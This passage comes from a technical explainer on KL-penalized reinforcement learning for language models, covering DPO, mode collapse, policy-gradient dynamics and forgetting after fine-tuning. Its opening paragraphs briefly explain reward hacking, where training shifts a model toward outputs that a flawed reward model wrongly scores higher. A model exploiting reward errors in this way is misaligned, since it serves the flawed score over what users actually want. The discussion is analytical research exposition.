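The optimum keeps the reference model's odds between two answers only if their rewards are exactly equal. A program that checks the final number gives exact ties, but a reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings, rarely gives two answers the same score. Suppose it scores confident answers 0.05 higher than otherwise identical hesitant ones. With β = 0.5, the odds of the confident version rise by 11 percent. With β = 0.01, they rise by a factor of 148, so a small β makes the optimum almost as sensitive to tiny differences as a linear program. *GARDO* (2025) uses the odds formula to explain reward hacking, the exploitation of errors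 in the reward. If the reward ranks a worse output above a better one, the optimum shifts the odds toward the worse one.

### Features that are more common in better answers

People usually care about a feature of answers, such as a phrase, a tone or a language, and less about the odds between two particular answers. Adding up π* over all answers that have a feature f gives its new rate:

$$\pi^*(f|x)=\pi_{\rm ref}(f|x)\cdot\frac{\mathbb E_{\rm ref}\big[e^{r/\beta}\,\big|\,f\big]}{\mathbb E_{\rm ref}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

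The numerator averages over the reference model's answers with the feature, and the denominator averages over all its answers. A feature therefore becomes more common if answers with it tend to get higher rewards, even if the feature itself adds no reward.

Suppose the reference model answers a problem correctly half the time and uses the phrase "let me check" in 60 percent of its correct answers and 20 percent of its wrong ones. Correct answers earn 1. For β = 0.5, the exponential is e² ≈ 7.39 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Three quarters of the answers with the phrase are correct, so the numerator is 5.79. The denominator is 4.19. The phrase becomes 1.38 times as common, rising from 40 to about 55 percent:

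| Kind of answer | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the phrase | 30% | 44% | 53% | 60% |
| Correct, without it | 20% | 29% | 35% | 40% |
| Wrong, with the phrase | 10% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| Wrong, without it | 40% | 22% | 10% | 0% |
| All answers with the phrase | 40% | 49% | 55% | 60% |

In every column, the phrase occurs in 60 percent of the correct answers. Deleting it from a correct answer would not change the reward, so the relative odds of the two versions stay the same. The phrase becomes more common overall only because correct answers do. If it occurred in 40 percent of both correct and wrong answers, it would stay at 40 percent overall for every β.

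With a 0/1 reward, the multiplier is always below 1/q, and it is largest for features that occur only in correct answers. Side effects can therefore be much larger on hard prompts. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, no feature can become more than twice as common, but if it solves the problem once in a hundred tries, a feature can become almost a hundred times as common when β is small enough.

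The optimum changes how often a feature appears only if the feature is linked to reward within a prompt. Suppose the model says "clearly" in 80 percent of its answers to easy questions and 20 percent of its answers to hard ones, regardless of whether the answer is right. Across all questions, "clearly" is more common in correct answers, because the model gets more of the easy questions right. But the formula applies to each prompt separately, and within each prompt the word is independent of the reward, so its rate doesn't change.

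When there are more than two reward levels, a feature's rate can change even if its correlation with the reward is zero. Suppose rewards of 0, 1/2 and 1 are equally common, and a feature occurs in every answer with reward 0 or 1 but in none with reward 1/2. Its correlation with the reward is zero, yet with β = 0.5 its rate rises from 67 to 76 percent, because the exponential gives answers with reward 1 more weight than those with reward 1/2. A feature keeps its old rate at every β only if it is equally common at every reward level.

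### Reward training as Bayesian updating

The closed form has the shape of Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, then π* is the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. The equal-odds result is then the familiar fact that an observation doesn't change the odds between two hypotheses that predict it equally well.

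On this reading, training can go wrong in two ways. The reward and β may define a bad target, or the target may be fine but training may fail to approximate it. A better optimizer helps only with the second problem.

One can also reach the target without any training. The simplest way, according to Korbak and colleagues, is filtering, which draws answers from the original model and discards the unacceptable ones. Filtering gives π* exactly if it keeps each answer with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and draws again after each rejection. With 0/1 rewards and β = 0.5, this keeps every correct answer and 13.5 percent of the wrong ones. In the example with the phrase, 88 percent of the remaining answers are correct and 55 percent contain the phrase, as in the table. Filtering doesn't change the model's weights, so it has no side effects on other prompts.

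Best-of-n sampling is a common variant that draws n answers and returns the one with the highest reward. If it breaks ties at random, it also preserves the relative odds of answers with equal rewards, since its choice among them depends only on how often the model draws each. With 0/1 rewards, the result is correct with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. In the example, the best of three answers is correct 87.5 percent of the time and contains the phrase 55 percent of the time, which matches the KL-penalized optimum for β ≈ 0.51. The matching β depends on the prompt. If the reference model is right only 10 percent of the time, the best of three corresponds to β ≈ 0.83. With more than two reward levels, the two methods generally give different distributions because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, not the distances between them.

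### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the closed form in reverse. Reward training from human feedback usually has two stages: fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model on that reward. DPO skips the reward model. It solves the closed form for the reward,

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

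and substitutes this into the standard model of preferences, in which a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Z involves a sum over all possible answers, which is far too large to compute. But as the derivation in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) points out, Z depends only on the prompt and the reference model. It is the same for both answers and cancels:

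$$P(y_1\text{ preferred})=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_1|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_2|x)}\Big).$$

DPO adjusts the language model π until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If people are evenly split between two answers, the best fit keeps the reference model's odds between them. If three quarters prefer the first, the best fit multiplies those odds in favor of the first by 3^{1/β}, which is 9 for β = 0.5.

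The reference model constrains the trained model less than the formula suggests, though. If the data contain only one judgment for each pair, the loss keeps falling as the odds of the preferred answer over the other grow, much like the logistic loss on separable data, so no finite change in the odds is optimal. The loss also depends only on those odds, so both answers can become less likely, and their probability can move to answers that nobody compared, without worsening the fit.

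### When the optimum itself has a single mode

Keeping the reference model's odds can be a drawback for anyone who wants varied output. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) call a distribution multimodal if all high-reward answers have high probability. They show that the KL-penalized optimum often isn't multimodal in this sense, for two reasons.

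One reason is that when β is small, small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, but their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a common setting according to GX-Chen and colleagues, the better answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The other reason is that when rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the reference model's probability ratios for any β. If one correct answer is 99 times as likely as another under the reference model, it is also 99 times as likely under the optimum.

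If two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely. They are equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in the logarithms of their reference probabilities. In one simulation, the rewards were 0.75 and 1, and the reference model made the lower-reward answer about 6.7 times as likely as the other. The formula predicts the switch at β ≈ 0.13, and the simulated preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

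*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that every answer with a nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability. But that probability could be 10⁻⁴³, which is too small for the answer ever to appear in practice.

The optimum can't introduce new behavior. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) make this point in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* about a related method whose target has the same form. That target can only preserve or reweight modes that the frozen reference model already has. The reference model has often already gone through supervised fine-tuning. If fine-tuning removed a habit of the pretrained model, penalizing distance from the fine-tuned model does not restore it.

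### Prompts that the penalty does not cover

The full objective is an average of J over the training prompts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the KL term inside this average, so the penalty measures changes only on those prompts. If all of them are arithmetic problems, the objective does not depend on how the model writes poems. Every way of writing poems is then equally optimal, and the training method determines which one results.

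A model with two weights shows how this can happen. On a prompt with features (a, b), it gives answer A instead of answer B with log-odds aw₁ + bw₂. Both weights start at zero, so A and B are equally likely on every prompt. The only training prompt has features (1, 1), A has a reward of 1 there, B has a reward of 0, and β = 0.5. The optimum has log-odds of 1/β = 2, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 reach it exactly. Gradient descent moves both weights equally and ends at (1, 1), which raises the probability of A on a second prompt with features (1, 0) from 50 to 73 percent. The weights (0, 2) are equally optimal, with the same reward and the same penalty, but would have left the second prompt unchanged. A larger β would reduce the change on the second prompt only by also reducing it on the first.

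### Training that does not reach the optimum

The closed form assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the best one. Neither is guaranteed for a real network. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) also notes that the exact KL divergence requires too much computation. Software therefore estimates the penalty from answers sampled from the model.

A small β also makes the optimum hard to find. By the second formula for J, a model π falls short of the best objective value by β·KL(π‖π*). Suppose π* divides its probability between two correct answers 60 to 40. A model that always gives the first one has a KL divergence of 0.51 from π*, so at β = 0.001 it falls short by only 0.0005. The optimal odds are the same for every β. But since both answers earn the same reward, only the penalty pushes the model toward those odds, and the strength of that push is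 proportional to β. Rare behaviors have even less influence on the objective. If a habit should occur in one answer in a thousand but occurs in one in a hundred, it lowers the objective by 0.007 at β = 0.5 and by 0.000014 at β = 0.001.

Trained networks can depart from the optimum even in simple settings. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* tested this on a small task with a limited number of actions, several of them correct, and computed the expected reward and the penalty exactly to avoid sampling noise. At the optimum, the relative frequencies of the correct actions should equal the reference model's for every β. With the standard penalties, the trained networks either lost correctness or drifted away from those frequencies. The paper's own penalty, which applies only to the proportions among correct actions, kept those proportions closer to the reference model's while correctness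 stayed high.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model to answer with either 1 or 2, rewarding both equally. Across a range of β values and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with a standard KL penalty ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favored. They present this as support for their theory, which explains it only in part. The optimum keeps the base model's odds, so it would almost always give 1 only if the base model already did. It also can't reverse those odds, so the runs that ended with 2 must have moved away from it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute such collapses to the way training without a penalty amplifies whichever answer is already more common. They argue that a KL penalty only opposes this effect and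 needs careful tuning.

Larger experiments can combine both problems. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat. On a scale where 100 is a model's mathematics score before chat training and 0 is its score after chat training without a penalty, the model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 68 with the standard KL penalty, and the model with 1.7 billion scored 26. The model with 4 billion scored −340, so it was worse at mathematics than it would have been without the penalty. The closed form can't explain this last result on prompts where the penalty applies and training succeeds, but the experiment doesn't show which of those two conditions failed.

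## Which of several equally rewarded answers policy-gradient training favors

Without a KL penalty, the training method determines how a model divides its probability among equally rewarded answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that policy-gradient training, like the KL-penalized optimum, keeps the original odds among those answers. Sinha and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training shifts probability toward whichever answer was already more common. The results differ because the two proofs cover different updates.

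### Policy gradients and GRPO

A policy gives the probability of each possible answer to a prompt, so a language model is a policy. Policy-gradient training raises the expected reward by gradient ascent. Because ∇π = π∇log π, the gradient is an average over the model's own answers:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

The baseline b is usually the average reward, and r − b is the advantage. Subtracting b does not change the average gradient, because probabilities add up to 1 and ∇log π therefore averages to zero. In practice, training estimates the average gradient from sampled answers, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Most convergence proofs assume that later rewards are discounted, meaning they count for less. This assumption doesn't fit language models, whose only reward usually comes at the end of an answer. *Why Policy Gradient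 Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) extends the theory to rewards that are not discounted.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of four answers earn 1 and the other earns 0, the correct answers each get an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect.

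*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists more than two dozen ways to weight the answers. If the weights depend only on whether an answer is correct and on the prompt's success rate, the average update for a prompt is a multiple of the gradient of its success probability. Apart from sampling noise and limits on large updates, these weightings differ only in speed and in which prompts they emphasize.

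Recipes differ in whether they add a KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues used one in their language-model experiments, while Shenfeld and colleagues set it to zero.

### The KL-minimality theorem

Shenfeld and colleagues consider a single prompt with finitely many answers and rewards of 0 or 1. Their theorem states that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy π with the smallest KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the starting policy. The proof treats training as a series of rounds with three steps:

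1. **Filter the answers.** Let S be the set of correct answers and π_t(S) their total probability in round t. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives $q_t(y)=\pi_t(y)/\pi_t(S)$. Any distribution q over correct answers satisfies KL(q‖π_t) = KL(q‖q_t) − log π_t(S). The last term does not depend on q, so q_t is the always-correct distribution closest to π_t.
2. **Imitate what remains.** With 0/1 rewards, the policy gradient equals π_t(S) times the average of ∇log π over q_t. A policy-gradient step is therefore a step toward imitating q_t, and it lowers KL(q_t‖π).
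3. **Repeat.** If every round completes the imitation, the procedure is a form of the expectation–maximization algorithm, and known results about that algorithm give the limit.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5 and correct answers A and B with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. Filtering out the wrong answers raises the probability of A to 0.6 and B to 0.4. A model that can represent any distribution matches these probabilities exactly after one round, and A is still 1.5 times as likely as B.

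The theorem requires several conditions besides 0/1 rewards. The policies must form an exponential family, meaning their log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing term. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally do not satisfy this. Every policy in the family must also give every answer nonzero probability, yet one of them must never be wrong. Both can hold only if the family includes its boundary, which a model with finite logits can approach but not reach.

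The most important condition is that each round completes the imitation, whereas real training takes one small step toward q_t and then computes a new target. Shenfeld and colleagues allow inexact rounds if the errors, measured by KL divergence, have a finite total. This claim is too strong as stated. Suppose the first round ends with probabilities of 0.01 for the wrong answer, 0.66 for A and 0.33 for B, an error of 0.02. If every later round is exact, the total error stays at 0.02, but A remains twice as likely as B instead of 1.5 times as likely. Later rounds do not correct this because each target is the filtered version of the current policy.

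The paper's experiments also suggest that real training does not reach the theorem's limit. In a small image task with several acceptable labels, a network trained directly on the KL-minimal labels forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

### How the likelier answer gains

Sinha and colleagues instead analyze gradient flow on a softmax policy with one adjustable logit $z_i$ per answer, where $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, gives the update for one sampled answer. If answer c has advantage a, its logit changes by η(1 − p_c)a, and the logit of every other answer o changes by −ηp_o a. In the example, the average reward is 0.5, so correct answers have an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong one has −0.5. In units of η, the changes are:

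| Sampled answer | Probability | Logit of the wrong answer | Logit of A | Logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| A | 0.3 | −0.25 | +0.35 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.25 | −0.15 | +0.40 |
| Average | | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

B gains more than A when the model samples it, but the model samples A more often. The average change in an answer's logit is its probability times its advantage, which gives the theorem of Sinha and colleagues:

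$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B}=p_A a_A-p_B a_B.$$

If A and B are the only correct answers, both advantages equal the probability w of a wrong answer, and the right side becomes w(p_A − p_B). The more likely answer gains until the model stops making errors. If two answers are equally bad, their advantages are negative, so the more likely one loses probability faster and their probabilities become more equal.

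Sampling adds noise to this trend. In the table, the logarithm of the ratio between A and B changes by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.35. With large steps, a few lucky early samples could therefore make B more likely than A.

### Natural policy gradient keeps the ratio

Natural policy gradient takes into account how strongly each parameter affects the model's probabilities. As *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in the parameters changes the distribution. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, compare the two methods for a softmax policy:

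$$\text{plain: } \frac{dz_i}{dt}=p_i a_i,\qquad \text{natural: } \frac{dz_i}{dt}=a_i.$$

Natural policy gradient raises the logits of equally rewarded answers by the same amount, so the odds between them stay constant. This is the multiplicative update from linear regression, applied to probabilities.

Similar results hold for tasks with many steps. According to *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (2024), one form of natural policy gradient converges exponentially fast to the optimal solution closest in KL divergence to its starting point. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that another form also converges to the optimal policy closest to the initial one, but under a different measure of distance.

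For plain gradient flow, the example has an exact solution. Over time, $e^{-z_A}$ and $e^{-z_B}$ fall at the same rate, so their difference is constant. The sum of all the logits is also constant. Setting the initial logits to the logarithms of the probabilities and writing u for $e^{-z_A}$ gives

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B}=1+\frac{5}{3u},\qquad \frac{w}{1-w}=\frac{0.03\,u^2(u+5/3)^2}{2u+5/3}.$$

As training proceeds, u falls from 10/3 toward zero:

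| Share of correct answers | A/B ratio, natural | A/B ratio, plain | Probability of B, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 90% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 28% |
| 99% | 1.5 | 4.8 | 17% |
| 99.9% | 1.5 | 12.8 | 7% |
| 99.99% | 1.5 | 38 | 3% |

At first B becomes more common, because the wrong answer loses so much probability. Later, probability also moves from B to A, and the ratio of A's probability to B's grows without limit. At any given accuracy, this ratio is the same for every weighting that only changes the speed of training, including GRPO's.

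The conditions of the KL-minimality theorem explain the difference. The error in each round is at least about w, the remaining probability of a wrong answer. Under plain gradient flow, w eventually falls like 1/(2t), where t is training time, so the errors have an infinite sum and fail even the theorem's weaker condition. Under natural policy gradient, w falls exponentially, which satisfies that condition. Natural policy gradient also leaves the odds unchanged at every step, which is an unstated requirement of the theorem.

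### Is collapse exponential and unavoidable?

Sinha and colleagues write that the ratio between two answers grows exponentially, but their theorem doesn't show this. Exponential growth would require the right side of their formula to stay above some positive number, and advantages shrink as the model improves. In the example, the ratio eventually grows like 0.53√t. With K equally likely wrong answers instead of one, it grows like $t^{K/(K+1)}$, which is still slower than linear. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the ratio in the example grow linearly if the groups are very large.

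Their abstract gives a different law, in which the log-ratio of two answers' probabilities changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards. Natural policy gradient follows this law, under which the odds of a higher-reward answer over a lower-reward one do grow exponentially. But equally rewarded answers keep the same relative odds, which contradicts the claim that training concentrates on one of them.

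They also write that collapse does not depend on the optimization algorithm, an entropy bonus (a reward for more random output) or a KL penalty. Natural policy gradient is a counterexample to the claim about the algorithm. The proof does not cover a bonus or penalty, because it differentiates only the expected reward and either one would add another term. If training starts at the reference model, the KL penalty has zero gradient at first, so the ratio in the example begins to rise. If training reaches the penalized optimum, the ratio returns to 1.5, but with a small penalty this may take far longer than a real training run.

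A language model builds an answer from many small choices, so it does not have one logit per answer. Suppose a model first chooses a polite or a curt tone and then solves the problem, using the same weights and succeeding equally often in both cases. The average update to the choice of tone depends on how much better answers with that tone do than the average answer. Both tones do equally well here, so even plain policy gradient leaves the odds between them unchanged on average. Now suppose the model uses separate weights to solve problems in each tone. The weights for the more common tone get more training, so that tone's success rate rises first, and the model then uses it even more. How training changes a behavior that doesn't affect the reward therefore depends on how much the model's weights for that behavior overlap with those for the task.

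### Inverse probability scaling

To stop common answers from gaining, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the current probability of the answer's outcome, such as its final result. They call this inverse probability scaling. Treating the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient gives

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k.$$

The logits stop changing when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the example, A and B end at 50 percent each, so this method does not keep the original odds either. It also earns less than the maximum reward when the best answers are not tied. With rewards of 1 and 1/2, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3 and the average reward is 0.83, while always choosing the better answer would earn 1.

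*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also argues for an even split among correct answers. The split depends on what counts as a separate answer. If two wordings of A count as separate answers, A receives two thirds of the probability instead of half, much as repeating a constraint moved the analytic center.

IPS-GRPO applies the scaling to GRPO. It estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group and sets a minimum for the estimate, so that rare outcomes do not receive enormous weights. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, a language model with four billion weights, on three tasks that have many valid solutions:

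- finding causal graphs that are consistent with a set of experiments
- reconstructing block structures from a view from above
- finding logical expressions that match partial data

Every valid solution earned a reward of 1, and all methods included a KL penalty. The table gives the share of valid solutions that appeared in samples from the trained model. FlowRL is another method designed to preserve variety.

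| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Block structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, but Sinha and colleagues do not report results for the model before training, so it is unclear how much of the missing variety GRPO removed and how much the model never had. The causal-graph result also comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and minimum probability. The others ranged from 17.6 to 42.2 percent, and groups of four did little better than ordinary GRPO.

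Another experiment tested whether training favors an outcome because the policy can reach it in more ways. On a small grid, 35 paths led to one outcome and 7 to another, with equal rewards. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both outcomes early in training but ended up choosing the one with 35 paths nearly every time. IPS-GRPO kept both outcomes about equally common but used only a few of the paths to each. It therefore preserves variety only among the outcomes the designer defines.

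Sinha and colleagues also tested the method on a small model that proposes drug molecules, with a budget of 10,000 evaluations. It produced 1,580 distinct molecules scoring above 0.85, compared with 418 for the standard method. On a harder version that allowed only certain chemical reactions and had half the budget, it produced 1,478 scoring above 0.80, compared with 1 for the standard method.

### Lost diversity in language models

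Researchers often measure variety by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Reward training commonly raises pass@1, but the original model often has a higher pass@k when k is large. A trained model's preference for one correct answer over other equally rewarded ones cannot directly explain this, because pass@k does not change when one correct answer replaces another.

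*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) argues that the original model can overtake the trained one because the model shares strategies across prompts. If each prompt had its own separate policy, exact gradient flow would never lower the success rate on any prompt, so the original model could not overtake the trained one. With shared strategies, natural policy gradient multiplies the odds between two strategies by an exponential of the difference in their average success across prompts. The odds stay the same if those averages are equal, but they can change between two strategies that tie on only one prompt.

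Suppose a model has two strategies and starts by using each half the time. The first solves prompts 1, 2 and 3, and the second solves prompts 3 and 4. Training favors the first because it solves more prompts:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the first strategy | 50% | 90% |
| pass@1, average over prompts | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| pass@10, average over prompts | 99.9% | 91.3% |

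On prompt 3, both strategies always earn the full reward, yet the odds between them go from 1:1 to 9:1. Natural policy gradient therefore guarantees constant odds only if updates on other prompts don't affect the choice. The loss in pass@10 comes entirely from prompt 4, which only the second strategy solves.

Liu proves that if each strategy solves some prompts that no other strategy solves, any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one prompt. Without that assumption, training can sometimes raise the success rate on some prompts without lowering it on any. Liu compares the theory with published results but does not train a language model to test it.

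Keeping a model's output random does not necessarily keep its solutions varied. Decugis and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 25,000 programming problems and compared many weightings of correct and wrong answers. Output randomness, measured by entropy, did not correlate with pass@100 across these runs. Weightings that emphasized wrong answers kept entropy high and improved pass@1 quickly, but eventually lowered pass@100.

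Diversity can also disappear because the reward itself favors common answers. Hwang and Hwang study test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards an answer for matching the majority of the model's own samples instead of a known solution. Even natural policy gradient then concentrates on common answers, whether or not they are correct. A large enough bonus for rare answers can prevent this. In their analysis, the bonus needs a coefficient above 1/log(G − 1) for groups of G answers, or 0.37 for groups of 16, when training adds it before dividing by the standard deviation. Adding it afterward requires a coefficient two to three times as large. In a test on 500 mathematics problems with a model of 1.5 billion weights, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse and raised pass@32 but lowered pass@1.

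## Abilities lost in supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

The loss in supervised fine-tuning depends on every word of the example answers, whereas a reward for the right final answer does not depend on the wording. A model trained on the examples therefore has to learn their tone, length and layout, even if its own way of answering was just as correct. Because tasks share weights, this extra learning can damage abilities unrelated to the new task. In most experiments, supervised fine-tuning causes more of this damage than reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning can also cause severe forgetting.

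### Comparisons on language models and a robot

Shenfeld and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a chat model with three billion weights, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a model with seven billion weights that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in simulation. Reinforcement learning used 0/1 rewards and no KL penalty. Other models produced the supervised examples. DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics solutions, GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers, and an older robot model supplied the arm movements. The researchers kept only successful examples.

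They measured forgetting on six benchmarks of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and for the robot, on opening and closing drawers. A method can seem to cause little forgetting just because the model has learned little, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method reached.

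As accuracy on the new task rose, the other scores barely changed under reinforcement learning but fell under supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with large losses. In chemistry and tool use, the losses were moderate at first and grew quickly at high accuracy. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed the same trade-off after supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry task.

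*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in four Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The training tasks were following instructions, general knowledge, and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that asks for an equation with a given result. The researchers tested each model on mathematics, two safety datasets, and the tasks it had not trained on. The supervised examples were correct answers from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. For the two larger models, the table shows the change on the new task, followed by the average change on the others, in percentage points. REINFORCE is a simpler policy-gradient method that, unlike GRPO, does not compare answers within a group.

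| Model and training task | Supervised | GRPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 | +17.8 / −7.7 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +8.6 / +0.1 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 | +7.5 / +0.8 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 | +5.7 / −2.9 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +6.4 / +0.6 |
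| Qwen 7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 | +11.9 / +0.1 |

The Countdown rows give the clearest comparison, because GRPO learned far more than supervised fine-tuning and still forgot nothing on average. On instructions, supervised fine-tuning learned more, which may explain part of its greater forgetting.

These experiments cover small models and short training, usually one or two passes over the data. Chen and colleagues used 10,000 to 13,000 training prompts per task. Forgetting here means a lower benchmark score, which a model can get without having lost the ability. In a test of chat answers, Llama 8B's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6 percent to zero after supervised training on Countdown, but was 42.0 percent after reinforcement learning. The supervised model had probably started to answer chat questions as if they were puzzles, which is a serious failure but may be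 easy to reverse.

Shenfeld and colleagues therefore also compared the internal representations of their fine-tuned models with the base model's, by checking which random Wikipedia paragraphs each model represents as similar to each other. On a scale where 1 means no change, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the supervised one 0.56, at similar accuracy on the new task.

### A toy task with many correct answers

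Reinforcement learning on a language model takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem, ParityMNIST. A network takes an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They pretrained a three-layer network on this task and on classifying pictures of clothing, with 500 images of each. They then trained it further on parity alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

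In pretraining, the parity labels were random digits of the correct parity, so a well-trained network gives each correct digit about 20 percent. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct digit. Supervised fine-tuning used one of three sets of labels:

- The first set labels every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1.
- The second labels even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5, at random.
- The third, called the oracle, draws labels from the pretrained network's own probabilities, after removing the wrong digits and rescaling the rest.

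All three sets of labels are correct, but they require very different amounts of change. Let π₀ be the pretrained network and π the fine-tuned one. If π₀ gives each even digit a probability of 20 percent and π learns to answer 0 with 99 percent probability, with the rest spread evenly over the other even digits, then KL(π₀‖π) is about 3.2. It is about 2.1 for the second set and zero for a network that keeps the even split.

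Supervised fine-tuning on either of the first two sets caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on the oracle labels caused less. Reinforcement learning therefore protects old abilities only because it ends at a solution fairly close to the original model, and supervised fine-tuning can protect them better if its labels specify an even closer one. In a further test, a network trained on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning network had the same trade-off as that network.

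### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Across about 500 runs per method, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve that predicts forgetting from the size of the change in the network. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that such a curve accounts for:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀‖π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π₀) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between the outputs | 0.80 |
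| Internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

When plotted against the first measure, all methods and labelings fell on the same curve. In the language models, the measure had an R² of 0.71. The distance the weights moved was a worse predictor, as one would expect if some directions in weight space matter much more than others.

Shenfeld and colleagues also rejected an explanation based on sparse updates. Other researchers had noticed that reinforcement learning leaves many weights exactly unchanged. This was a rounding effect, because the 16-bit number format used in training cannot register very small updates. Training with 32-bit numbers removed the sparsity without changing the models' performance.

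Chen and colleagues found a weaker relation in their own experiments, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL(π₀‖π) and forgetting (a linear R² of only 0.27). Reinforcement learning had both the smallest divergences and the least forgetting, but between two kinds of supervised training, the one with the larger divergence often caused less forgetting. On the general-knowledge task, Llama 1B lost 34.6 points at a divergence of 39 with one kind and 28.9 points at a divergence of 48 with the other. They estimated the divergences from only 100 examples, so some of the scatter may be noise.

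Divergence on the new task also can't determine forgetting by itself. In the earlier two-weight model, two solutions had the same divergence on the training prompt, but only one changed the answer to a second prompt. A close relation between divergence and forgetting, like the one in ParityMNIST, must therefore come partly from how networks train and what the tasks have in common. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism for it.

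### Training on the model's own answers

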